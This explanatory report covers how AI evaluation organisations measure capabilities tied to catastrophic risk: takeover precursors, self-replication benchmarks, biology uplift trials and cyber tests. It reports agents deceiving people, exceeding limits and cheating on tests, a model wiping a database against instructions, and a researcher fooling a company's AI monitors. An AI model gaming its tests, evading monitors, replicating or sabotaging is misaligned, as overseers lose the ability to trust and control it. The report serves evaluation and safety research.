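# How evaluation organisations choose capability measurements for catastrophic-risk questions

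## What evaluators measure and why it bears on catastrophe

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do when given the tools, time and help to do its best. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests on their own products. Since 2023, a handful of outside organisations, both private and government, have also run them to find out whether a model could cause a catastrophe or help someone else cause one. Because evaluators cannot stage a catastrophe, they test something smaller and safer, such as whether a model can break into a practice computer network, and use the result as evidence about the larger danger.

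### What counts as a catastrophe

Definitions of catastrophic risk vary, but California's SB 53 sets one in law, with numerical thresholds. The statute applies to "frontier" models, a common term for the most advanced ones. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (*Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025, ETO AGORA's online copy of the statute). According to the California Assembly analysis of the bill, the harm has to arise from a single incident, so the definition excludes damage that builds up over thousands of small events.

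The law also limits which kinds of incident count. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's guide, lists them: a model helps to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or another serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. Risks from information that the public can already get do not count, so testers have to find out what a model adds to that information.

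Some of the events evaluators worry about could harm far more than fifty people. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, fears that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a paper from the evaluation group Apollo Research, grades such events by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun). The Californian figures measure only severity, so an accident that kills sixty people meets the legal threshold whether it ends the same day or nobody can stop it.

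### Who does the testing

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents, models that work through a task step by step with software tools. It assesses whether developers are on track to lose control of these agents and publishes its findings for the public, governments and companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. METR produced twelve in partnership with the developer and the other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, with no company involved. Donations pay for most of its work. It takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models.

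The AI Security Institute (AISI) does its testing for the UK government. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It later moved to the Cabinet Office under a reorganisation set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* in July 2026. AISI says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its *Our Research Agenda* covers a wider range of risks than METR does: cyberattacks, dangerous uses of biology and chemistry, crime, AI systems that act without human oversight, and the manipulation of people.

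Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce and focuses on national security. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI dating from 2024 continue on renegotiated terms. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov.

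Apollo Research, SecureBio and Epoch AI are smaller specialists. Apollo became known for testing whether models deceive the people who run them, and developers have asked it to test models before release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, writes tests of biological skill that developers use on their own models. Epoch tracks the whole field's progress and publishes its data for anyone to use. It combines the results of many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) into a single Capabilities Index. Anthropic keeps its own version of that index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Epoch and METR also share a benchmark, MirrorCode, in which an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code.

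### Ability, attempt and safeguards

An AI system can do serious harm only if three conditions hold. It must have the ability to cause the harm, which evaluators call capability. Either a person must misuse it, or the model must tend to act in ways nobody intended, which evaluators call its propensity. The safeguards must also fail: the model's training to refuse, the software that monitors it, and the staff who could shut it down.

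METR sorted the evidence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) into means, motive and opportunity. The report assessed whether agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings. On means, agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power.

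For the third heading, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for some weeks, acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the scheme almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, and monitors can read the reasoning that current models write out as they work. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

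For misuse, evaluators generally assume that a person will make the attempt. They still have to distinguish whether a model will help from whether its help would work. AISI, for example, has sent models a large set of requests for help with crime, including one about embezzling from a company without alerting its auditors, and counted how often the models gave a substantial answer. A high count suggests weak refusal training, but it does not establish that the advice would have worked. Testers often need to limit the effect of safeguards to measure ability on its own, so developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

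### Why evaluators began with ability

METR says that its research has historically focused on what agents can do, and that it took up questions of intent and containment more recently. This order makes sense because a model's inclinations and the quality of monitoring hardly matter if the model cannot do the harmful thing at all. A finding of inability also applies regardless of who uses the model or how it is inclined to behave, whereas good behaviour in tests is evidence only about the situations tried. The effectiveness of safeguards also changes as developers revise them and users look for ways around them.

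Ability is also easier to score than propensity. In one common format, a tester hides a piece of text, the "flag", on a target computer, and the model either retrieves it or doesn't. Propensity has no comparable marker, and a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere. METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks in its 2026 assessment.

However, this argument works only while models fall short, and they fall short on fewer tasks each year. METR's About page used to include finding new security flaws in a list of things that AI would probably do one day. METR has since removed the item and noted in a footnote that AI systems can now do it.

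In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) explained that it had tested capability rather than alignment (whether a model's aims and conduct match what people intend) because it considered capability the more important limiting factor for catastrophic loss of control with current models. It expected alignment to matter more as capabilities improved. Its view of current models fits the assessment from earlier in the year, in which agents had some motive and opportunity but lacked the means to make a rogue deployment last.

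The same evaluation gives a good reason to take the second half seriously, because the model's propensity to cheat prevented a robust measurement of its ability. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests or breaking their rules instead of doing the tasks, and METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had run on the same software. Estimates of the model's time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete, varied so much depending on how these attempts were treated that METR considered none of the estimates robust.

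METR was somewhat reassured because the misbehaviour was overt and OpenAI had caught and reported incidents of its own, so worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A sceptic could object that this reasoning treats misbehaviour as reassuring and its absence as worrying. The objection has some force, and answering it requires evidence beyond behaviour alone. METR says that ordinary testing before release cannot settle whether models are learning to evade monitors, because that requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. It therefore now studies alignment, whether agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

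### The working vocabulary

Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get a model to show its full ability in a test. A model's first attempt can be a poor guide to what it can do, so evaluators may give it better instructions, train it further or find a way past its refusals.

Much of the help a model gets comes from a scaffold, the software around it that provides tools and runs it step by step as an agent. An accountant, similarly, will prepare a tax return far better with the year's receipts, a calculator and a checklist than from memory. A score therefore describes the performance of a model together with its scaffold.

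Uplift is how much better or faster people do a task with an AI system than without it. For misuse, uplift comes closer than the model's own score to showing how much the model would help someone cause harm. AISI measures it by comparing people who have a model with people who have existing tools such as internet search.

A threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, at which a developer or government has said that stronger precautions are needed. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that a threshold should point to a potentially severe risk, be testable by evaluators, and trigger action when reached. The institute's eventual aim is to fix in advance which test results would count as reaching a threshold.

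Developers write thresholds into their safety policies, an approach that METR helped prototype and many companies have since adopted. OpenAI judged that its GPT-5.6 models were a meaningful step up in cyber capability but stayed below "Critical", the top level in its policy, because in testing they could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. Governments have mostly let companies choose the level. SB 53, as MultiState (2025) describes it, requires large developers to publish a framework that defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and then to apply mitigations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies and notes that the previous regime rested largely on voluntary commitments.

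Even when a threshold is written down, someone has to judge whether it has been crossed. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI itself, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's staff, who compared the policy with her colleagues' findings and thought Anthropic had apparently crossed the threshold already. Cotra is well informed, but the phrase is vague enough that others could interpret it differently.

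### From tasks to the world

Even with a precise threshold and a clean test, a score only describes a model's performance on a set of tasks, while the people deciding whether to release the model need to know what harm it could cause. Suppose a model finds the flag on a practice server. Whether a criminal group with the same model could shut down a hospital depends on the group's skill and patience, how well the hospital maintains its systems, whether the developer notices the traffic, and how fast the staff can go back to paper. The test measures none of these. AISI warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, and it says that without detailed work on the paths from capability to harm, evaluators cannot turn results into risk assessments at all. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) includes a better understanding of how benchmark scores relate to real-world capabilities among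 its research aims.

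## Deriving a measurable ability from a feared outcome

Before evaluators write a test, they try to establish how its score would relate to the outcome they fear. They start with that outcome and describe a threat model, a path to it from something an AI system can do. Then they look for steps on the path that require an ability today's systems may lack. If the path fails without that ability, evaluators call the ability a precursor capability and measure it instead of the outcome.

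In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), METR's co-founder gave the example of an AI system that finds its own computers to run on. An evaluator first breaks this scenario down into activities. A large model needs a lot of hardware, so one activity might be finding a criminal group that will rent out its servers while the government tries to prevent the deal. The evaluator then turns the activity into a task that runs the same way every time. The task loses some realism because METR cannot let a model do business with actual criminals.

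The test task closest to the feared scenario might take an agent several weeks and cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars in computing. Evaluators can't repeat that often, so they replace it with a larger number of shorter tasks, whose average depends less on luck. Barnes hoped eventually to reduce the test further, to a set of questions about whether a model recognises the right next step. Each reduction makes the test cheaper but weakens its connection to the feared scenario.

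### METR's two precursors to AI takeover

In November 2025, METR applied this method to AI takeover while assessing OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In a takeover, AI systems would defeat human civilisation, strip governments of power and perhaps kill very large numbers of people. METR acknowledged wide disagreement about how likely this is. The abilities a takeover would require seemed far off, so METR picked two abilities that would come earlier and make a takeover much more plausible.

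METR thinks the risk of AI takeover is probably low if AI systems can neither automate AI research and development (R&D) nor carry out rogue replication. For AI R&D, METR set the bar at systems that speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, compared with researchers who use no AI, or that otherwise set off a rapid "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI improves AI. Rogue replication is the ability to acquire and maintain the resources a system needs to run independently of people, and to keep anyone from shutting it down.

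Automating AI research does no damage by itself. Barnes told Filan that calling it a threat model was, strictly, a category mistake, though her colleagues' views varied. She used it to judge how soon developers need to take precautions. Once AI greatly speeds up AI development, any other dangerous ability might follow soon afterwards, and someone who stole such a model from a poorly guarded company could use it to develop those abilities too.

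The idea of rogue replication came from a search for the earliest seriously destructive thing an AI system could do, before it far surpassed people in any one field. Barnes suspected that terrorist groups and rogue states do less harm than they might because they cannot cheaply recruit as many clever experts as they want. A model that can seize computers and copy itself removes that limit.

She also cared about both abilities because they undermine every other test. An evaluator who finds that a model cannot design a bioweapon has tried a limited number of prompts and tools on a limited budget. A model that could raise billions of dollars, run many copies of itself and improve its own scaffold could try far harder than the evaluator did, so the finding would be weak evidence of what that model could do.

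A tenfold speed-up is an effect on a workplace, so METR still had to work out what a model must be able to do to produce it. If an AI system writes all the code, but researchers need a fraction *r* of the time they would have spent writing it to read, correct and understand it, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*r*. The limit is five times at *r* = 0.2 and ten times at *r* = 0.1. METR thought detailed review probably takes more than a tenth of the original time in at least some areas, so for a tenfold speed-up, a system would have to do nearly all of the engineering with very little checking. The argument is weaker if those areas make up only a small share of the work, but it gives evaluators two things to look for, engineering skill and enough reliability that people can stop checking.

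For rogue replication, METR put most weight on the opposition a model would face. A rogue model would have to manage complicated operations while police and fraud-prevention teams looked for it. METR's reasoning and AISI's division of its own replication tests suggest the following components.

| Precursor | Component ability | Can evaluators test it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI R&D automation | Writing and debugging research code | Yes, with tasks that software can score |
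| AI R&D automation | Running experiments on limited computing power | Yes, by comparison with human experts on the same problem |
| AI R&D automation | Working reliably with little human review | Partly: success rates on long tasks show reliability, but in tidier conditions than a company's |
| AI R&D automation | Telling a promising approach from a dead end | In principle, by turning such decisions into questions |
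| Rogue replication | Getting money and computing power | Yes, in simplified form |
| Rogue replication | Getting hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Yes, in simplified form |
| Rogue replication | Copying itself onto new machines and keeping access to them | Yes, in simplified form |
| Rogue replication | Evading people who are trying to find it and shut it down | Hardly, because a safe test has no real police or fraud teams |

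*METR Updates & Research Directions*, a talk from when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was new, describes one of METR's research tasks, in which an AI agent has to build a language model that fills in missing words, without using division or exponentiation. The restriction rules out the standard tutorial, so the agent has to solve the sort of problem people meet when developing new models. METR collected about 44 days of human expert work on tasks of this kind and tracked how the experts' scores rose hour by hour, so it could place an agent's score on the same curve.

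Such tasks still leave a gap in the threat model. In an example protocol for testing autonomous AI systems, METR (2024) listed as an open question what a system would need in order to double the pace of AI progress. A few narrow abilities might be enough, or the system might have to automate the whole research process. A high score on engineering tasks is more alarming if a few narrow abilities are enough.

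### AISI's tests of self-replication

AISI has tested the steps of replication separately, using a benchmark called RepliBench. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, covering four stages: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computers, copying the model onto them, and keeping it there. In some tasks, an agent has to pass the identity checks that financial services run on new customers, or buy computing power from a cloud provider.

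The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across the 11 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The five strongest models in the third quarter of 2025 did best at simplified versions of the early steps, getting money and computers, but struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and keep their access.

AISI warned that a model that succeeds on these tasks might still fail outside the laboratory, where it would have to complete several actions in sequence without being detected. AISI thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage this. As a rough illustration, if each of four stages had an independent 60% chance of success, the chance of completing all four would be 0.6⁴, or about 13%. If the chances varied between stages but had the same average, the overall chance would be lower.

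But a model that made ten independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether it gets ten attempts depends on whether anyone notices the first failure and acts on it, which AISI's tasks leave out. The rise from 5% to 60% is therefore good evidence that the component skills improved fast, but much weaker evidence about whether a model could survive in the wild. This evidence is also more than a year old, and models have improved since.

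AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously, but a person could still create a rogue agent deliberately. As METR pointed out in its protocol, someone could steal a model's weights and then train or instruct the model to replicate.

### Why METR tests whole tasks

AISI's results show where a model gets stuck, which is useful if evaluators have picked the right components. METR was less confident that it could pick them. Filan asked Barnes why METR gives agents whole jobs, when academic researchers more often test a particular kind of reasoning. She answered that it is hard to know in advance which ability is the limiting one. Researchers have a poor record of identifying it. They have repeatedly said that only a machine with general human-level intelligence could solve some problem, and then seen a model solve it in an unexpected way. If evaluators could identify the limiting ability,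 a quick test of it would be ideal, because they could run it on every new model and not worry while the results stayed the same.

Barnes thought the choice of problems was partly to blame. Benchmark builders favour questions that people can label quickly or collect from the internet, and models often master those before they can do the real work. A medical exam, for example, predicts fairly well how good a doctor a person will be, but it is much less reliable for a model, because models combine strengths and weaknesses in ways that people don't. She had also considered testing key decisions on their own, such as whether to abandon a failing approach. But in most cases she could think of, a model could learn to answer such examples about as well as people do once researchers had collected a reasonably large set of them.

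METR's early work on GPT-4 shows that testing whole tasks can reveal which abilities limit a model. Before the model's release, METR found that it struggled to use websites. Better tools might fix this within months, and METR didn't want it to make every task fail, so a person operated the browser for the model. GPT-4 could ask for a description of the page, or tell the person to click a button or type in a box. If it had then completed the tasks, browsing would have been the limiting ability, and a new tool could have made the model dangerous. It ran into other obstacles instead, which gave METR a better reason to think the model was far from having the abilities it feared.

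Whole tasks take more resources to test than components, and a failure may have several causes that evaluators have to separate by reading what the agent did. But testing whole tasks helps evaluators avoid ruling out a threat too early. Failing one component rules out a threat only if the model has no way around that component. A model that fails a bank's identity check, for example, seems unable to obtain computers legitimately, but it might steal them.

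### Red lines and general measures

Evaluators also have to decide how specific to make the test. With a red-line test, they check for one performance that would, on its own, call for serious precautions. Barnes gave Filan the example of whether a model could cut the cost of running AI models by as much as a top research engineer could in a day. A pass has a clear meaning, but the fails before it look much the same whether a model is five years or five months from passing.

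Red-line tests are also difficult to build, because the tasks are long and few people can check them. METR gave one of these tasks to a research engineer from Anthropic, who spent the whole session on an ambitious approach that didn't work and scored zero. Since an expert can score zero by choosing a bad strategy, a model's zero may also be weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

For its 2024 protocol, METR wanted a continuous measure on which equal steps would mean equal increases in dangerous ability. Evaluators could then work out how the score grows as developers use more computing power and forecast when it will reach a given level. They could also express a safety margin in the same units and tell how close each company was to needing a particular precaution.

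METR also had a statistical reason to use an average over many tasks. A rule such as "the model does this at least once" depends heavily on chance, so the same model can meet it in one round of testing and fail in the next, and a company that dislikes the result can rerun the test until it gets a better one. An average varies less between rounds and is less distorted if the model has memorised one of the tasks.

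The drawback of measuring a general ability is a looser connection to any actual threat. METR acknowledged on its 2024 resources page that its tasks had no close link to particular threat models. The tasks measured something more like the ability to do professional engineering and research without help, and METR wanted to add tasks that matched the steps of concrete threats.

Tailoring tests to a particular threat matters less if models that improve at one ability also tend to improve at the others. Barnes wanted someone to check how well scores on tasks for one threat predict scores on tasks for another. If the tests mostly measure whether a model can "put one foot in front of the other", as she put it, a general measure would work nearly as well as a tailored one. AISI's replication results give some reason to tailor, since the same models did well at getting money and badly at keeping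 access, although the access tasks may simply be harder.

A general measure still needs a threshold. In 2024 METR had no full set of thresholds it felt able to defend, and offered only a bound that it called very conservative. It thought a model that scored below the equivalent of one hour of human work was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer then built a successor with four times the effective computing power. METR meant the score as an early warning. A developer with a worrying result would often do best to pause and build more specific tests, because heavy precautions might address a danger that didn't exist. Because a company under pressure to release could design the new tests to give the answer it wanted, METR called for independent experts to scrutinise them.

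Barnes suggested ways to get some of the benefits of both. Evaluators can write the hardest test they are confident a model would pass before it became dangerous, then move the test closer to the dangerous ability as their methods improve. They can also make a red-line task easier by giving the model hints or splitting the job into parts. If a model passes only the easier version, the gap between that version and the full task serves as a safety margin.

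### Paths that avoid the precursors

A model could be dangerous without either of METR's precursors. In 2024, METR gave two examples that its tasks would not detect. One was a model with extraordinary powers of persuasion but little skill with computers, and the other was a model that knew nothing about software but excelled at everything else. METR argued that the earliest dangerous autonomous systems would probably be quite general, and that other evaluations should cover the exceptions, just as biological and cyber threats need their own tests. Barnes told Filan that if copies of a model could not plan together or share what they learned, they would have to be exceptionally persuasive to do great harm.

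Sabotage inside an AI company is a harder objection to answer. An agent working there already has computers and access to internal systems, so it could corrupt safety research or weaken security without renting a server or making any researcher ten times faster. METR conceded in November 2025 that undetected sabotage could leave people less able to prevent a later takeover. The forum post *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, written in a personal capacity, treats such sabotage as a serious danger from systems of roughly human ability.

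METR had covered general sabotage in its report on GPT-5 but left it out of that assessment. It explained that deciding which kinds of sabotage should count had become harder the more it worked on the question, and that a convincing answer might require much closer cooperation with the developer. It still considered whether the model might be tampering with the evidence, because that bore on its own results.

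These are good reasons not to offer a weak assessment of sabotage, but they also limit the conclusion. METR judged the overall risk of takeover from OpenAI's agents over the following six months to be very low because both precursors looked unlikely. That inference holds only if takeover by a route that bypasses them is also unlikely. The following year, METR did examine agents working inside four AI companies for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and it tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026.

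### Starting from severity and persistence

A broader objection is that a fairly small group of people imagined these threat models, so a list of them may reflect their worries more than what is likely to happen. *The Loss of Control Playbook* by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) offers some evidence. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems, only 12 of them concrete enough to put a cost on. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two involve engineered pandemics, and two involve the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four cover war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and manipulation.

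They took this distribution as a sign of where scholars have focused, and did not estimate how likely any scenario is. Their method also influenced the selection because it required each scenario to have a price, which favours extinction, whose cost is unusually easy to calculate. They left out human disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over the world, because it was too uncertain.

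The researchers placed the 12 scenarios on two scales from 0 to 100, one for severity and one for persistence, with economic damage as the measure of both. Damage of *d* dollars scores 100 × log₁₀(*d*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so $1 scores 0 and $550 trillion, the highest estimate, scores 100. They then divided the scale into three degrees:

- Deviation is minor harm that people can contain cheaply. It ends at $1.4 billion, a score of about 62, which is a threshold from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, adjusted for inflation. When an AI coding system wiped a company's database despite instructions to change nothing, that was a deviation.
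- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity. The four extinction scenarios belong here.

With this scale, evaluators can look for abilities that would make an incident large or hard to stop, without starting from a particular scenario. Rogue replication mainly makes an incident hard to stop, while automated AI research could enlarge almost anything else that went wrong. In one of the bounded scenarios, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. The AI persists by holding on to machines it has already entered, so testing whether a model can buy cloud computing would reveal little about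 this danger. AISI's tasks on keeping access are more relevant.

The scale is still too crude to be used for much more. Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for persistence, so they gave each scenario the same value on both axes. All the points therefore lie on a diagonal, and readers cannot use the chart to tell a severe incident that is easy to stop from one that is not. Stix and colleagues also found no consensus on which abilities an AI system would need to cause a loss of control, what those abilities consist of, or at what level they become dangerous.

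For that reason they recommend that policymakers start instead with where companies deploy AI systems and what tools and permissions they give them. Limits on these choices could help even in scenarios nobody has imagined. A company deciding how strict to make these limits would still need some idea of what its model can do.

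## Choosing the kind of test for biological and cyber threats

Threat models for biological weapons and cyberattacks usually start with a person who wants to do harm but lacks the skill. Evaluators want to know how much of the missing skill a model could supply, either by advising that person or by doing the work itself. They have four main kinds of test for this.

The simplest kind of test is a question set. Evaluators give a model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. AISI calls this a common technique for assessing models quickly. In an agent task, evaluators give the model tools and a working computer system, and software checks whether the model reached the goal. A long simulated exercise joins many such tasks into one operation. For cyberattacks, evaluators run the exercise on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where a model can safely attempt a multi-step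 attack. In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and count how many in each group succeed.

Tests vary widely in cost. A large biology trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a post for METR (2026) by Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial. A leading set of virology questions cost an estimated $0.4 million to build. Cyber tests are cheap to run once built. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a short task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6. One attempt at a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either model.

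| Kind of test | Cost | Speed | Realism | What a low score supports | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | About $0.4 million to build the virology set | Days for each new model | Low: nobody acts on the answers | The model is unlikely to stand in for an expert adviser | The model has useful knowledge, which a novice may or may not be able to apply |
| Automatically scored agent task | About $12 to $15 per short cyber task, once built | Quick to repeat on each new model | Moderate: the model acts, but on one isolated problem | The model lacks that skill, if testers gave it enough help | The model has that skill, but may be unable to combine it with others |
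| Long simulated exercise | About $85 per attempt, once built | Quick to repeat, slow to build | Higher: the model must link many steps, usually with nobody opposing it | Little by itself, because one hard step can block everything after it | The model can complete a whole operation under the simulated conditions |
| Controlled trial with people | $1.9 million for the largest public biology trial | More than a year to prepare and run | Highest: real people do physical work | AI gave these people no large advantage, if enough of them took part | AI makes people more able to do the work |

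A low score on an easy, artificial test is more informative than a high one. If a model can't diagnose a failed experiment that an expert has described clearly, it is unlikely to help a novice who can't describe the problem. A correct diagnosis is much weaker evidence that the model could help the novice, who would still have to ask the right question, understand the answer and carry it out by hand. Success in a realistic test leaves fewer of these steps untested, but failure can have many causes besides a weak model.

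### Virology questions and laboratory protocols

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure the practical know-how that virologists pick up from colleagues and rarely write down. The test, described in SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, has 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. Each question describes a laboratory situation and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Sixty-eight virologists, with almost six years of research experience on average, contributed more than 500 candidate questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed every question, and SecureBio removed those that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

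To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to the areas they said they knew best, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, from early 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, also beat the median virologist, so models had overtaken the typical expert about a year before SecureBio had the results to show it.

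Scores have risen since. In April 2026, SecureBio had one week to test pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. The later version scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Of the other models SecureBio had tested, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had also outscored every expert.

The experts scored low against an answer key that records what several virologists agreed on. SecureBio found that individuals were worse at identifying this consensus than it had expected, and suspects that models do better because their training text contains the views of the whole field. In a laboratory, a virologist with a puzzling result would ask colleagues, so comparing models with one expert working alone overstates the models' advantage in practice.

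SecureBio left material it judged too hazardous out of the test and says the test does not measure hazard itself. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, likewise treats the test as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge", not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

AISI tests knowledge in a similar way, with more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry. But AISI considers knowledge far from enough to match the support a PhD researcher gives in the laboratory, so it also has models write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Other AI models grade each protocol out of ten, and a score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component. To check the grades, AISI had some protocols tried in a real laboratory. Models began producing feasible protocols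 in late 2024.

AISI also ran a version with people. Non-experts who used frontier models to write a virology protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If one in five of the internet group had succeeded, for example, just over half of the AI group would have.

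That is a large effect, but it concerns a written document. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Its participants also worked entirely on computers.

### The trial in a physical laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the comparison in a laboratory instead of on a screen. Most of them work at Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to have access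 to AI and the internet and 76 to have access to the internet alone.

Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training but no scientific instruction, and had to work out which procedures and materials they needed. The AI group could use any of the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Hong and colleagues picked these models partly for their scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

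The trial had five tasks. Three of them (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) formed a core sequence that served as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic code. The trial used a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the share of people in each group who completed all three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. The widest gap was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. The AI group did slightly worse in molecular cloning, at 16% against 18%.

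Because so few people finished the sequence, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a moderate hindrance to an improvement of about two and a half times, and the analysis gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. An unplanned analysis deserves less trust than a registered one because researchers can choose their method after seeing the data. But this one uses much more of the evidence, and other versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

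Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. People with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

### How high test scores and a null trial can both be correct

Part of the answer is that fewer participants finished the core sequence than expected, which reduced the trial's statistical power. Hong and colleagues designed the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study expected 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Two more finishers in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. The main result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect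 but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

But chance can't explain everything, since the pooled estimate is also modest. The two tests measure different things. On the virology test, the model receives an expert's question in technical language, often with a photograph chosen to show the problem. In the trial, the model received whatever a novice thought to type. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although more than two-thirds of the virology questions contain one.

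A model can also outscore most experts and still get more than half the questions wrong, as o3 did when it beat 94% of virologists. An expert may recognise a wrong suggestion and ask again, but a novice may spend a week on it. In the molecular cloning task, the AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but requested the correct ones at about the same rate, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. AISI had seen a related weakness in its tests of DNA design on computers, where models could find the individual pieces but struggled to put them in the right order.

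The internet group also set a higher baseline than many people had expected. SecureBio had removed questions that a web search could answer, so its test is sensitive to what a model adds to the web. The laboratory tasks were not filtered this way. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had thought would be hard to learn without a teacher. Some laboratory skills are probably easier to learn by watching someone than by reading even accurate text.

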